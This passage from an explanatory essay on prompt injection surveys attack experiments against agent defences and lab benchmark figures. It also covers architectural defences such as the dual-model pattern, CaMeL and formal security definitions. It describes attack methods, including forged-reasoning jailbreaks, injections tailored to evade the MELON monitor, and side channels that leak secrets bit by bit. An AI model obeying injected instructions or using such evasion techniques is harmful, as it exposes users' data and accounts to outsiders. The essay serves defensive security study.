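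Finding more attacks doesn't necessarily produce a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two published attack programs against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tried three new attacks on both versions. These attacks succeeded on up to 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's collection, and up to 11 against the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

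Forty tasks is a small number, and the researchers had picked ones where simple attacks were already known to work, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They think that once an attack program finds a trick that works, it repeats the trick in new words. The checks meant to force variety compare only the wording, so the model trains on thousands of reworded copies of a few attacks.

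### Twelve defences under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection hold up to adaptive attackers. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with whichever methods seemed most likely to work.

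They used four methods. The first uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a prompt would bring it closer to the attacker's goal. The second is reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI uses it for Atlas. The third is a repeated search in which one model proposes variants of the most promising attacks so far and another scores them. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat 40 challenges.

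The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. Attacks found by the search method succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

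Defences that train the model did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search method succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks found with reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters that screen text for injections. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text.

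A more ingenious defence, MELON, compares two runs of the agent, much as Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference compares two runs of a system. The first run is normal, and the second replaces the user's request with a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't have been the cause, so MELON attributes the action to the text the agent was reading. The search method got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about its design. When the attacking model was given the design, it wrote injections that stayed inactive in the second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

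The human competitors beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where both were tried, the search method succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. For the people, a challenge counted as beaten if any of several hundred beat it, so the 100% isn't the chance that one person would succeed.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and often details of the defence, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They warn that the attack success rates for different defences aren't comparable. A real attacker may have less time and know less. Still, a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence is secure, because the same defences had low rates on such lists and then failed against these attackers.

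### Recognising the speaker or recognising the trick

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for this gap between fixed tests and determined attackers. Suppose an agent reads a web page that tells it to upload a file of passwords, and it ignores the instruction. It might have done this because the instruction came from a web page, in which case it should ignore any other instruction on the page too. Or it might have done this because the request looked like a typical attack, in which case a less typical one could succeed. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly ignore such instructions for the second reason.

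Their evidence begins with the role classifier they had tried on the gardening conversation. They relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output, then ran the classifier on them in four models. The messages still scored between 76% and 88% for the user role, and never more than 20% for the tool role.

They then tested whether an attacker could exploit this confusion by adding text in the style of a model's private reasoning to harmful requests. Out of 313 such requests, six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% under no attack or a standard one, and with about 60% on average when the forged reasoning was added. The attack worked about as well when the forged argument was absurd, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt. But when another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the style, the success rate dropped from 61% to 10%.

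The user was the attacker in that experiment, which makes it a jailbreak. Ye and colleagues tested prompt injection separately, using an agent that had access to a file of secrets and was asked to summarise a web page. An ordinary hidden command succeeded at most 2% of the time against five of the six models and 26% against the sixth. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. In a further test without forged reasoning, they put one fixed command into 212 different framings and made 1,000 attempts. The command succeeded in 2% of attempts when, according to the classifier, the model read it as least like a user's words, and in 70% when the model read it as most like them.

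Rewording a text can change more than its style, so the drop from 61% to 10% isn't conclusive by itself. However, the classifier's scores also fell. The forgeries averaged 79% for the reasoning role, higher than the models' real reasoning at 68%, while the reworded versions scored 29%. A bigger limitation is that Ye and colleagues could look inside only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may distinguish between speakers better.

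If Ye and colleagues are right, each additional trick a model learns to recognise also makes it more likely to refuse legitimate requests. For example, an agent that treats all uploads as suspicious will sometimes refuse an upload its own user asked for.

### What the labs' own tests report

Anthropic publishes more figures on injection than its competitors. In 2026, VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 included a single injection score, for known attacks through connected services, while Google's for its Gemini 3 models included none. The table's rates for OpenAI and Google models therefore come from tests that Anthropic reported. The table covers May 2025 to July 2026. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models, built or helped to build several of the tests.

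| Model | Published | Test | Attempts allowed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic's set of about 600 scenarios | One overall score | 29%; with added safeguards, 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Gray Swan's older test | 1; 10; 100 | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Gray Swan's older test | Up to 100 | As high as 92% |
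| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anthropic's browser test | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks; with added safeguards, 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Controlling a computer through its screen | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% (with added safeguards, 57.1% at 200) |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan's newer test | 15 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Gray Swan's newer test | 1; 15 | 3.1%; 20.0% |
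| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Gray Swan's newer test | 1; 15 | 0.5%; 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan's newer test | 1; 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 of 40 scenarios; with added safeguards, 0.18%, in 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 of 14 scenarios; with added safeguards, 0.25%, in 1 of 14 |

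The July figures are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Those for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat, the browser figures for Opus 4.5 are from Anthropic, and the other November 2025 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

Most of these rows can't be compared with one another. In the February document, Opus 4.6 let through 0% of attempts in the coding test. In the July document, the later Opus 4.8 let through 7.03%, and 17.44% when it answered without reasoning first. These figures don't establish that Anthropic's models became worse, because the two documents may have used attackers of very different strength.

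Comparing figures with different units can also mislead. VentureBeat writes that 78.6% of attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded by the 200th attempt, but this is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The matching figure for Opus 5 is 1 scenario in 14, or about 7%. Comparing 78.6% with 0.54% would make the improvement look more than ten times as large as it was.

Comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons across tests. On Gray Swan's newer test, Opus 5 let 2.0% of attackers through within 15 attempts, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test draws on 1,130 attacks that people devised in a public competition and that worked on several models. The Claude models were tested without added safeguards, and the others were tested in their public versions, with whatever safeguards their makers include. Anthropic gives no direct comparison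 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, because participants in the competition had practised on that model. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it built the test with Gray Swan, the UK and US governments' AI institutes and other developers, which makes the test harder to skew in its favour.

In coding, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. This is a real improvement, but the test is weaker than it may seem because Anthropic used attacks that the automated attacker had refined against earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5. Even so, 200 attempts succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Added safeguards, which check web pages and other tool results for injected instructions, reduced this to four.

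The best result is for browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent try, the rule of thumb for tests with no successes still allows a true success rate of about 2%. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had described prompt injection as far from solved, and its best results then were much worse. Outside attackers with time to study Opus 5 in particular would need to test whether the problem is now solved. Anthropic was still setting up a public competition for this when it published the results.

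### Is the weakness built in?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that training will ever be enough. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the familiar comparison with SQL injection, an attack on databases, gives people false hope. He writes that many experienced web engineers think the two problems are alike and expect the same kind of solution.

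Parameterised queries work because a database already treats commands and data differently. Training a language model to prefer some instructions, or marking which parts of a prompt are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance nobody will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

David C suggests another comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy. This is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a person who lacks that authority. For example, a clerk who may not touch the payroll files might ask a backup program that can write to any folder to save his backup over one of them, and the program does it. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the clerk's permissions before acting for him. An email assistant can go wrong in the same way, but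 it has no reliable way to tell whether an instruction to forward a document came from its owner or from a message it has just read. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and the impact of an attack instead of waiting for a complete fix.

Others have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI wrote in its post on Atlas that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) reports that Brave, which makes a rival browser, had warned that every browser with a built-in AI agent is vulnerable. Ariel Fogel of OWASP told a security conference in June 2026 that the problem remained unresolved in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

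Sander Schulhoff, who helped run the human competition for Nasr and colleagues, says that engineers can be almost certain a bug in ordinary software is gone once they patch it, but after training a model to resist an attack they can be almost certain the problem is still there, because some other wording will work. The retrained models in the experiments above fit this description well. Schulhoff slightly overstates how reliable software patches are, as the failure of Perplexity's first patch showed.

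David C's argument explains why the problem is hard, but it doesn't prove that the problem is permanent, and he writes only that it "may" never be fully mitigated. People also hear all speech through one channel, yet they learn whose instructions to follow. Ye and colleagues could train their classifier only because role labels leave a trace in a model's activations. Style outweighs this trace, but that seems to be a fault in how people build and train current models, and other designs might correct it. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues suggested altering the internal representation of every token according to its rank, and several groups have since tried versions of this. According to Ye and colleagues, we still don't know whether any of these versions can produce a clean separation.

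Training models to better identify where text comes from would not fully solve the problem either. The agent that installs a program from a website may correctly identify which instructions came from the website, but it still has to follow some of them, and an attacker can make a harmful instruction look like a useful one. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks posing as a necessary step in the user's task were common and effective.

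### Will better models see through it?

Optimists reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice it was being manipulated, much as an experienced assistant would wonder why an email about a meeting asks for the company's bank details. Some of the July figures support this. Within 15 attempts, 20.0% of attackers got past Sol, the most capable of the three versions of GPT-5.6, compared with 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two.

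Other figures suggest that capability isn't the main cause. GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than its predecessor. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 stronger than Opus 5 at hacking and biology, yet slightly more attackers got past Mythos 5 (2.6%). Reasoning before acting helped Opus 4.8 a good deal in the coding test but did not help Opus 5. Results differ more between companies than between successive OpenAI models, probably because some companies have put more effort into this kind of training.

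An agent that can notice when it is drifting from its task may not need to recognise manipulation. PIPETTE, built by the researchers who compared the two attack programs, trains an agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. Help Net Security reports that standard injections then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. The training did not make the agent overcautious, since Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (64.95%, up from 61.86%). These figures are impressive for such a small model, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

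### Agents and employees

People who accept that some attacks will always work often point out that organisations already depend on staff who can be tricked. Some employees fall for phishing emails, for example, but companies don't stop using email. OpenAI likewise compares prompt injection to scams, and says it wants people to trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

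The comparison helps rebut the idea that an agent must be perfect before anyone can use it, but it is less reassuring about how failures would be distributed. If 1,000 employees receive the same phishing email and each has a 1% chance of falling for it, about ten will, and at least one of the other 990 will very likely report it. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one agent receive the same hidden instruction, and that one in a hundred such instructions fools every copy while the rest fool none. The average failure rate is the same, but the second organisation could lose far more in one attack. Anthropic itself warns that a single instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

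Real copies of a model are somewhat less uniform, because their word choice is partly random and they work on different tasks. In Anthropic's test of screen control, roughly 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and all the successes were in the same scenario, so an attack that works in one setting may fail in most others.

An attacker can also rehearse against an agent in a way that he can't against a person. For the price of a subscription, he can try out lies in private on the model that a company uses until one works. Anthropic replies that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is good when the target is a company's private system, but weaker when it is a consumer browser, which is much the same for everyone. The company under attack won't see the rehearsals either,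 although the model's provider might.

Volume matters too, because an employee may read a hundred emails a day, while a popular agent reads pages and messages for millions of people. An attack success rate that would be excellent for an employee can still mean many successful attacks across a whole product. If attackers placed a million injections in front of such agents and 0.2% worked, which was the success rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's newer test, there would be 2,000 victims. The million is hypothetical, and ordinary criminals would probably use weaker attacks than the ones Gray Swan selected.

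A large advantage of identical copies is that a developer can correct them all at once. OpenAI sent its retrained agent to every Atlas user, whereas a company teaching its staff to recognise a new scam has to train each person and repeat the training the next year. If developers find new attacks before criminals do, this advantage could outweigh much of the danger from sharing a weakness, though it helps less with the first attack of a new kind.

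Organisations also don't rely mainly on making their staff impossible to deceive. A company worried about fake invoices may teach its clerks to spot them, but it will also limit how much one clerk can pay and require a second person to approve anything larger. OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check carefully before confirming a purchase or a message, and give it narrow tasks instead of broad discretion over their email. David C goes further and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

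## Can the software around a model guarantee what the model cannot?

Engineers can assume that somebody will eventually deceive the model, and write ordinary software around it to restrict what a deceived model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict aim for this approach. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings.

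### What an attacker needs

In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and the ability to send information out. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub had all three. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, it could open private code, and it could publish proposed changes where an attacker would see them.

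Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison lists 14 earlier cases, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard, and says the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the third, the route out. That route is hard to block completely, because almost any contact with another computer can carry data. For example, to display an image, a program has to request it from a server, and the address it requests can contain stolen text. People who choose which tools to connect to an agent don't get this protection, because no single company controls the combination.

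Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea into a design rule. The second property becomes access to sensitive systems or private data, and the third the ability to change anything or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or read all mail but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

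OpenAI's demonstration with the resignation letter shows why the broader version is useful. The attack stole no data, so it falls outside Willison's definition. The broader version covers it because a mailbox is a sensitive system and sending a message from it changes something.

Meta's diagram, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it, labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong. The recruitment bot that strangers hijacked on Twitter in 2022 read untrusted tweets and could post in public. It needed no access to private data to threaten the president in its owner's name. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test attack that didn't depend on private data either, in which a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent an agent to an attacker's website. In the text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most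 serious consequences of prompt injection, and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance because a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Separating the planner from the text

The assistants people most want have all three properties, because they read their users' email, know their users' affairs and reply for them. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building such an assistant from two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between them.

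Suppose the user asks for a summary of his latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and have it summarized. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model has handled only the two names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only when the answer is a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that it is on the list.

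Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. A hostile email could also lead to a deceptive summary that persuades the user to paste his private data into a website, which would leak the data without any tool sending it.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a more basic gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, adding that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up both and send the document. But the quarantined model gets the address from the notes,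 so anyone who can edit the notes can change where the document goes without changing the plan.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, the DeepMind team's solution. Its planner is a model that receives only the user's request and turns it into a complete program in a restricted version of Python. The program can call tools and use a quarantined model to extract information from text. The planner doesn't receive the results of either.

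A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values come from which others. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two labels the interpreter attaches to each value. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may read it. A value derived from an untrusted one also counts as untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. No model takes part in this decision. The policy is much like the reference monitor that Anderson proposed in 1972, but it checks where the data came from as well as who is asking.

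Suppose Priya makes the request about Bob, and an outsider with access to the meeting notes has replaced Bob's address with his own. The document is a supply contract that Priya has already shared with Bob. The table shows a simplified version of the planner's program and the labels on each value.

| Step of the program | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes = read_file("meeting notes")` | The altered notes | Notes file | Everyone with access to the notes |
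| `name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)` | "Supply contract" | Notes file, quarantined model | Everyone with access to the notes |
| `address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)` | The outsider's address | Notes file, quarantined model | Everyone with access to the notes |
| `doc = fetch_document(name)` | The contract | Document store, notes file, quarantined model | Priya and Bob |
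| `send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)` | None until the policy allows the call | | |

Suppose the email policy allows a message only if the recipient's address came from the user's own request or the recipient may already read everything in the message. Otherwise the interpreter stops and asks the user. Here the address came from the notes file and the outsider isn't among the contract's readers, so neither condition is met. The interpreter doesn't send the contract and asks Priya about the address, which she doesn't recognise.

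If nobody had altered the notes, the real address would have had the same Sources label, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. The message would still have been sent without Priya's approval, since Bob is allowed to read the contract. But if Priya had never shared the contract with him, which may be why he asked for it, she would have had to approve the message even though the request was honest.

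The outsider could also write an instruction in the notes to forward all of Priya's mail. The quarantined model might well be fooled, but it has no tools, and the interpreter can reject any answer that isn't an email address. If the outsider replaced the name of the contract with that of a salary list, the policy would stop the message because Bob isn't allowed to read the list. But if he used the name of an outdated draft that Bob is allowed to read, every check would pass and Bob would receive the wrong document.

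### What the design guarantees

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks. Using OpenAI's o3 model, the agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, no attack within its threat model succeeded, but the agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

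AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed that results on such a list can be misleading. CaMeL's structure is a better reason to trust it. If the interpreter works correctly, it makes no call that the policy forbids, and untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program or change the order of its steps. The text can at most affect which of the branches the planner wrote the program follows, and what values the tools receive. Both guarantees hold however badly the quarantined model behaves, but they don't ensure that the planner understood the request or that the policy is sensible.

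*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) notes that CaMeL's designers argued from its design that it has these properties but didn't prove it, and sets out what a proof would have to establish. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference is too strict for a useful agent, so Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same checks but whose model never obeys untrusted text.

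In simplified form, let A(s, t) be what an attacker sees from the real agent when the private data are s and he has written the text t. Let R(s, t) be what he would see from the imaginary agent. The real agent is secure if, whenever

A(s₁, t) ≠ A(s₂, t)

for two possible secrets and some text t, there is also some text t′ for which

R(s₁, t′) ≠ R(s₂, t′)

This means an injection can't help the attacker tell two secrets apart unless some ordinary use of the agent would also have done so. Suppose an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar doesn't violate this condition, because a meeting request would have worked too. An injection would violate it by making the assistant send a password reset code, which it wouldn't send in ordinary use.

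Dongol points out a weakness in this definition. Suppose an agent tells callers whether a PIN they guess is correct. For any two PINs, some guess would distinguish them, so the agent counts as secure even if an injection makes it read out the whole PIN.

He applied the definition to 25 miniature agents. Without labels, the dual-model design leaked because the quarantined model could copy private notes into an answer that the plan then sent. CaMeL-style labels prevented this however the quarantined model behaved, but in that example they also blocked the honest reply. A monitor that denies every call is secure by this definition, so a proof of security needs a separate test of whether the agent still does its job.

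He also proved a general theorem that an agent is secure, whatever its plan, if, when it first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could misuse. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the moment when the model obeys it doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees messages but not their timing.

Meta suggests letting an agent browse the internet first, then permanently cutting off its outside communication when it opens internal systems. One of Dongol's examples follows almost the same order and still leaks, because the agent already has private information in its memory when it reads the hostile text. Meta's sequence is therefore safe only if the agent starts without private information.

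Dongol wrote the proofs with help from Claude. The proofs passed the checks of Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step. A reader doesn't have to trust Claude, just as a CaMeL user doesn't have to trust the quarantined model, because conventional software checks the model's output in both cases.

### Simpler limits

Beurer-Kellner and his co-authors, from companies and universities including Google, IBM and ETH Zurich, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

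| Design | Example | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A service chatbot picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing by way of the results |
| Plan, then execute | An assistant commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss before it reads anything | Change the body of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
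| Dual model | A quarantined model finds an address that the planner uses without seeing it | Supply a false address |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Change the contents of a message |
| Context minimisation | A sales chatbot turns a customer's request into a database query and deletes the request before it replies | Affect the query |

Some products already had limits like these. Bargury's essay on hard boundaries (limits that ordinary software enforces), which Zenity Labs republished in 2025, describes how Salesforce's Einstein assistant searches customer records. The assistant displays the results in a fixed panel and the model never reads them, so an instruction planted in a customer's record never reaches the model. This design is close to an action selector. Microsoft's Copilot didn't display images from addresses that the model had written,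 which prevented attackers from using those addresses to send out stolen data. ChatGPT used a separate check to confirm that an image's address came from the user, not the model.

Bargury's team found that text retrieved from a company's documents could set off a new action in Copilot, such as a web search. He also mentions that Microsoft could have given the job of reading those documents to an agent that couldn't search the web.

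These limits work because they are crude. If the model never sees a customer record, nobody has to decide whether the record looks suspicious, but the model can't summarise it either.

### Later designs and their use

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents normally look at the screen before every click, which CaMeL's planner can't do. The adapted planner instead writes a program that covers foreseeable situations. The program uses a quarantined vision model to check, for example, whether a cookie notice is visible, and takes the corresponding branch. These programs average about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo's tasks, and roughly half of each program never runs.

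The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. The protection is also weaker. A policy can check the address in a call that sends an email, but the screen position of a click doesn't show what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues therefore left such policies out, and an attacker who fooled the vision model could steer the program down a harmful branch, as the fake cookie notice did.

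CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. Suppose a rule requires an agent that handles security alerts to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after hours of expensive analysis. CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of every route it could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If CaMeLoT finds one, the planner uses it to correct the program.

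CaMeLoT can also enforce a liveness property, a rule that something must eventually happen, such as closing every open incident ticket. A check at the moment of a tool call can't express such a rule. CaMeLoT doesn't predict how many times a loop will repeat, so it allows for any number and may reject a safe program.

Strict label checks can greatly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. In tests of *SPA* (2026), another design that plans first, four attacks succeeded when the software didn't check labels, all in banking tasks. With the checks on, none succeeded in 949 runs, but the completion rate fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted output from one tool to another that required trusted input. CaMeL's completion rate fell by only seven points, though with a different model and different policies. A developer could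 reasonably decide that stopping those last four attacks didn't justify losing nearly half the completed tasks, unless the agent was moving large sums of money.

CaMeL also requires developers to rebuild an agent around its interpreter. Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules, can work with an existing agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, tested Progent with a small open model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they had written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent. The agent also made about 15 times as many model calls, because Progent uses a model to write and update its rules.

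These results are encouraging but limited, and nobody has peer-reviewed them. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one adaptive attack and think its polite wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. They warn that no one has yet tested systems like CaMeL and Progent as rigorously as Nasr and colleagues tested the twelve earlier defences.

Companies have adopted the general idea more readily than the full designs. In mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Bargury greeted Meta's rule with "Hard boundaries becoming popular!" Coding agents often come with a sandbox, an area of the computer that limits which files and connections they can reach. However, Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that users may have to switch it on themselves, and that the documentation for one agent, OpenClaw, describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

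A sandbox also has less information to work with than CaMeL does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on how companies could use the design, points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the model send secrets in an ordinary-looking email. CaMeL can let one email through and stop another because it tracks where each email's address and contents came from.

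### Who writes the rules, and who says yes

Somebody has to write the policies, and CaMeL's designers list this among its burdens. A bank can write a few careful rules for payments, but a household assistant might need rules for every combination of friend, shop and document. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles with such policies himself and is very nervous about asking ordinary users to think about them.

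The labels can also be wrong. Most of these systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, so the protection fails if they paste in text from a hostile website. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES, a similar system, treats unlabeled data as trusted, so an attacker could exploit any data a programmer forgot to label.

When no policy fits, the software usually asks the user. People who see too many questions stop reading them, and even experts make mistakes when they're tired. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Companies also have a reason to ask less often. In 2026, Willison noted in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default on most of its plans. In this mode, its coding agent Claude Code works without asking for approval at each step.

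What the user approves also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply and the software then allows the agent to send one message. An injection can use that permission to send private data before the real reply goes out. If the user approves the exact message, the agent can send nothing else. This is much safer, but the user has to read more each time. It also leaves a small leak, because an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

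Side channels like this one are hard to eliminate. Suppose a program sends an outsider the message "1" if the quarantined model answers yes to a question and "0" if it answers no. Neither message contains anything private, so CaMeL's normal checks allow both. But if an injection makes the answer depend on private notes, which message is sent reveals one bit, and 14 such answers can reveal a four-digit PIN. CaMeL's stricter mode also labels values with the conditions they depend on, which should close this channel, although Dongol left the proof for later.

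According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker triggers on purpose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python because errors can change a program's path in ways that are hard to follow, and suggests a language with the labels built in.

Some tasks don't fit the approach. An agent that installs a program by following the steps on a website can't plan those steps in advance, because they are on a page that the planner must not read. Even when the plan works, an attacker can feed the agent false information. If a hostile review makes an agent's summary of a hotel false, the summary still goes to the person who asked for it, so it violates no policy. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm. It may be minor when someone is choosing a hotel, but it would matter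 more in a summary of a patient's test results.

### Why jailbreaks are different

All these designs protect a user from text that he didn't write. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the labels correctly show that the request came from him. If he asks how to make a poison, the planner receives the instruction from a trusted source, and the answer goes back to him. No private data leaks, and no tool takes an unauthorised action. Narisetty and colleagues call harmful words a failure of content and harmful actions a failure of authorisation, and their threat model treats the user's own request as trustworthy. To withhold some answers and not others, the software would have to judge what the answers mean, which is the job of a safeguard classifier.

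Software outside the model can still defeat a jailbreak when the developer controls its target. If a customer talks a sales chatbot into offering a car for a dollar, the dealer's software can ignore the offer and take the price from its own database. A company that runs an agent on its own machines can also restrict the agent's network access, so that a user who jailbreaks it can't use it to attack strangers. The company can't enforce that restriction if the user runs the agent on his own computer, because he sets the agent's permissions.

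When the harm comes from information the model can provide, the closest equivalent to removing a tool is to leave that information out of its training. But this also denies the information to honest users, such as the hospital administrator who wants to test her repair.

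## How have frontier labs blurred safety and security in their documents and products?

Frontier labs' own documents show that they use refusal training, classifiers, sandboxes and approval prompts together, and don't sort them consistently under "safety" and "security". Critics such as Bargury and the security researcher Johann Rehberger go further and say that labs now rely on soft boundaries where they used to rely on hard ones, because customers want agents that do more and ask for approval less often. Some of this is also documented, but the claim about motives is mostly inference.

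### What the frameworks mean by security

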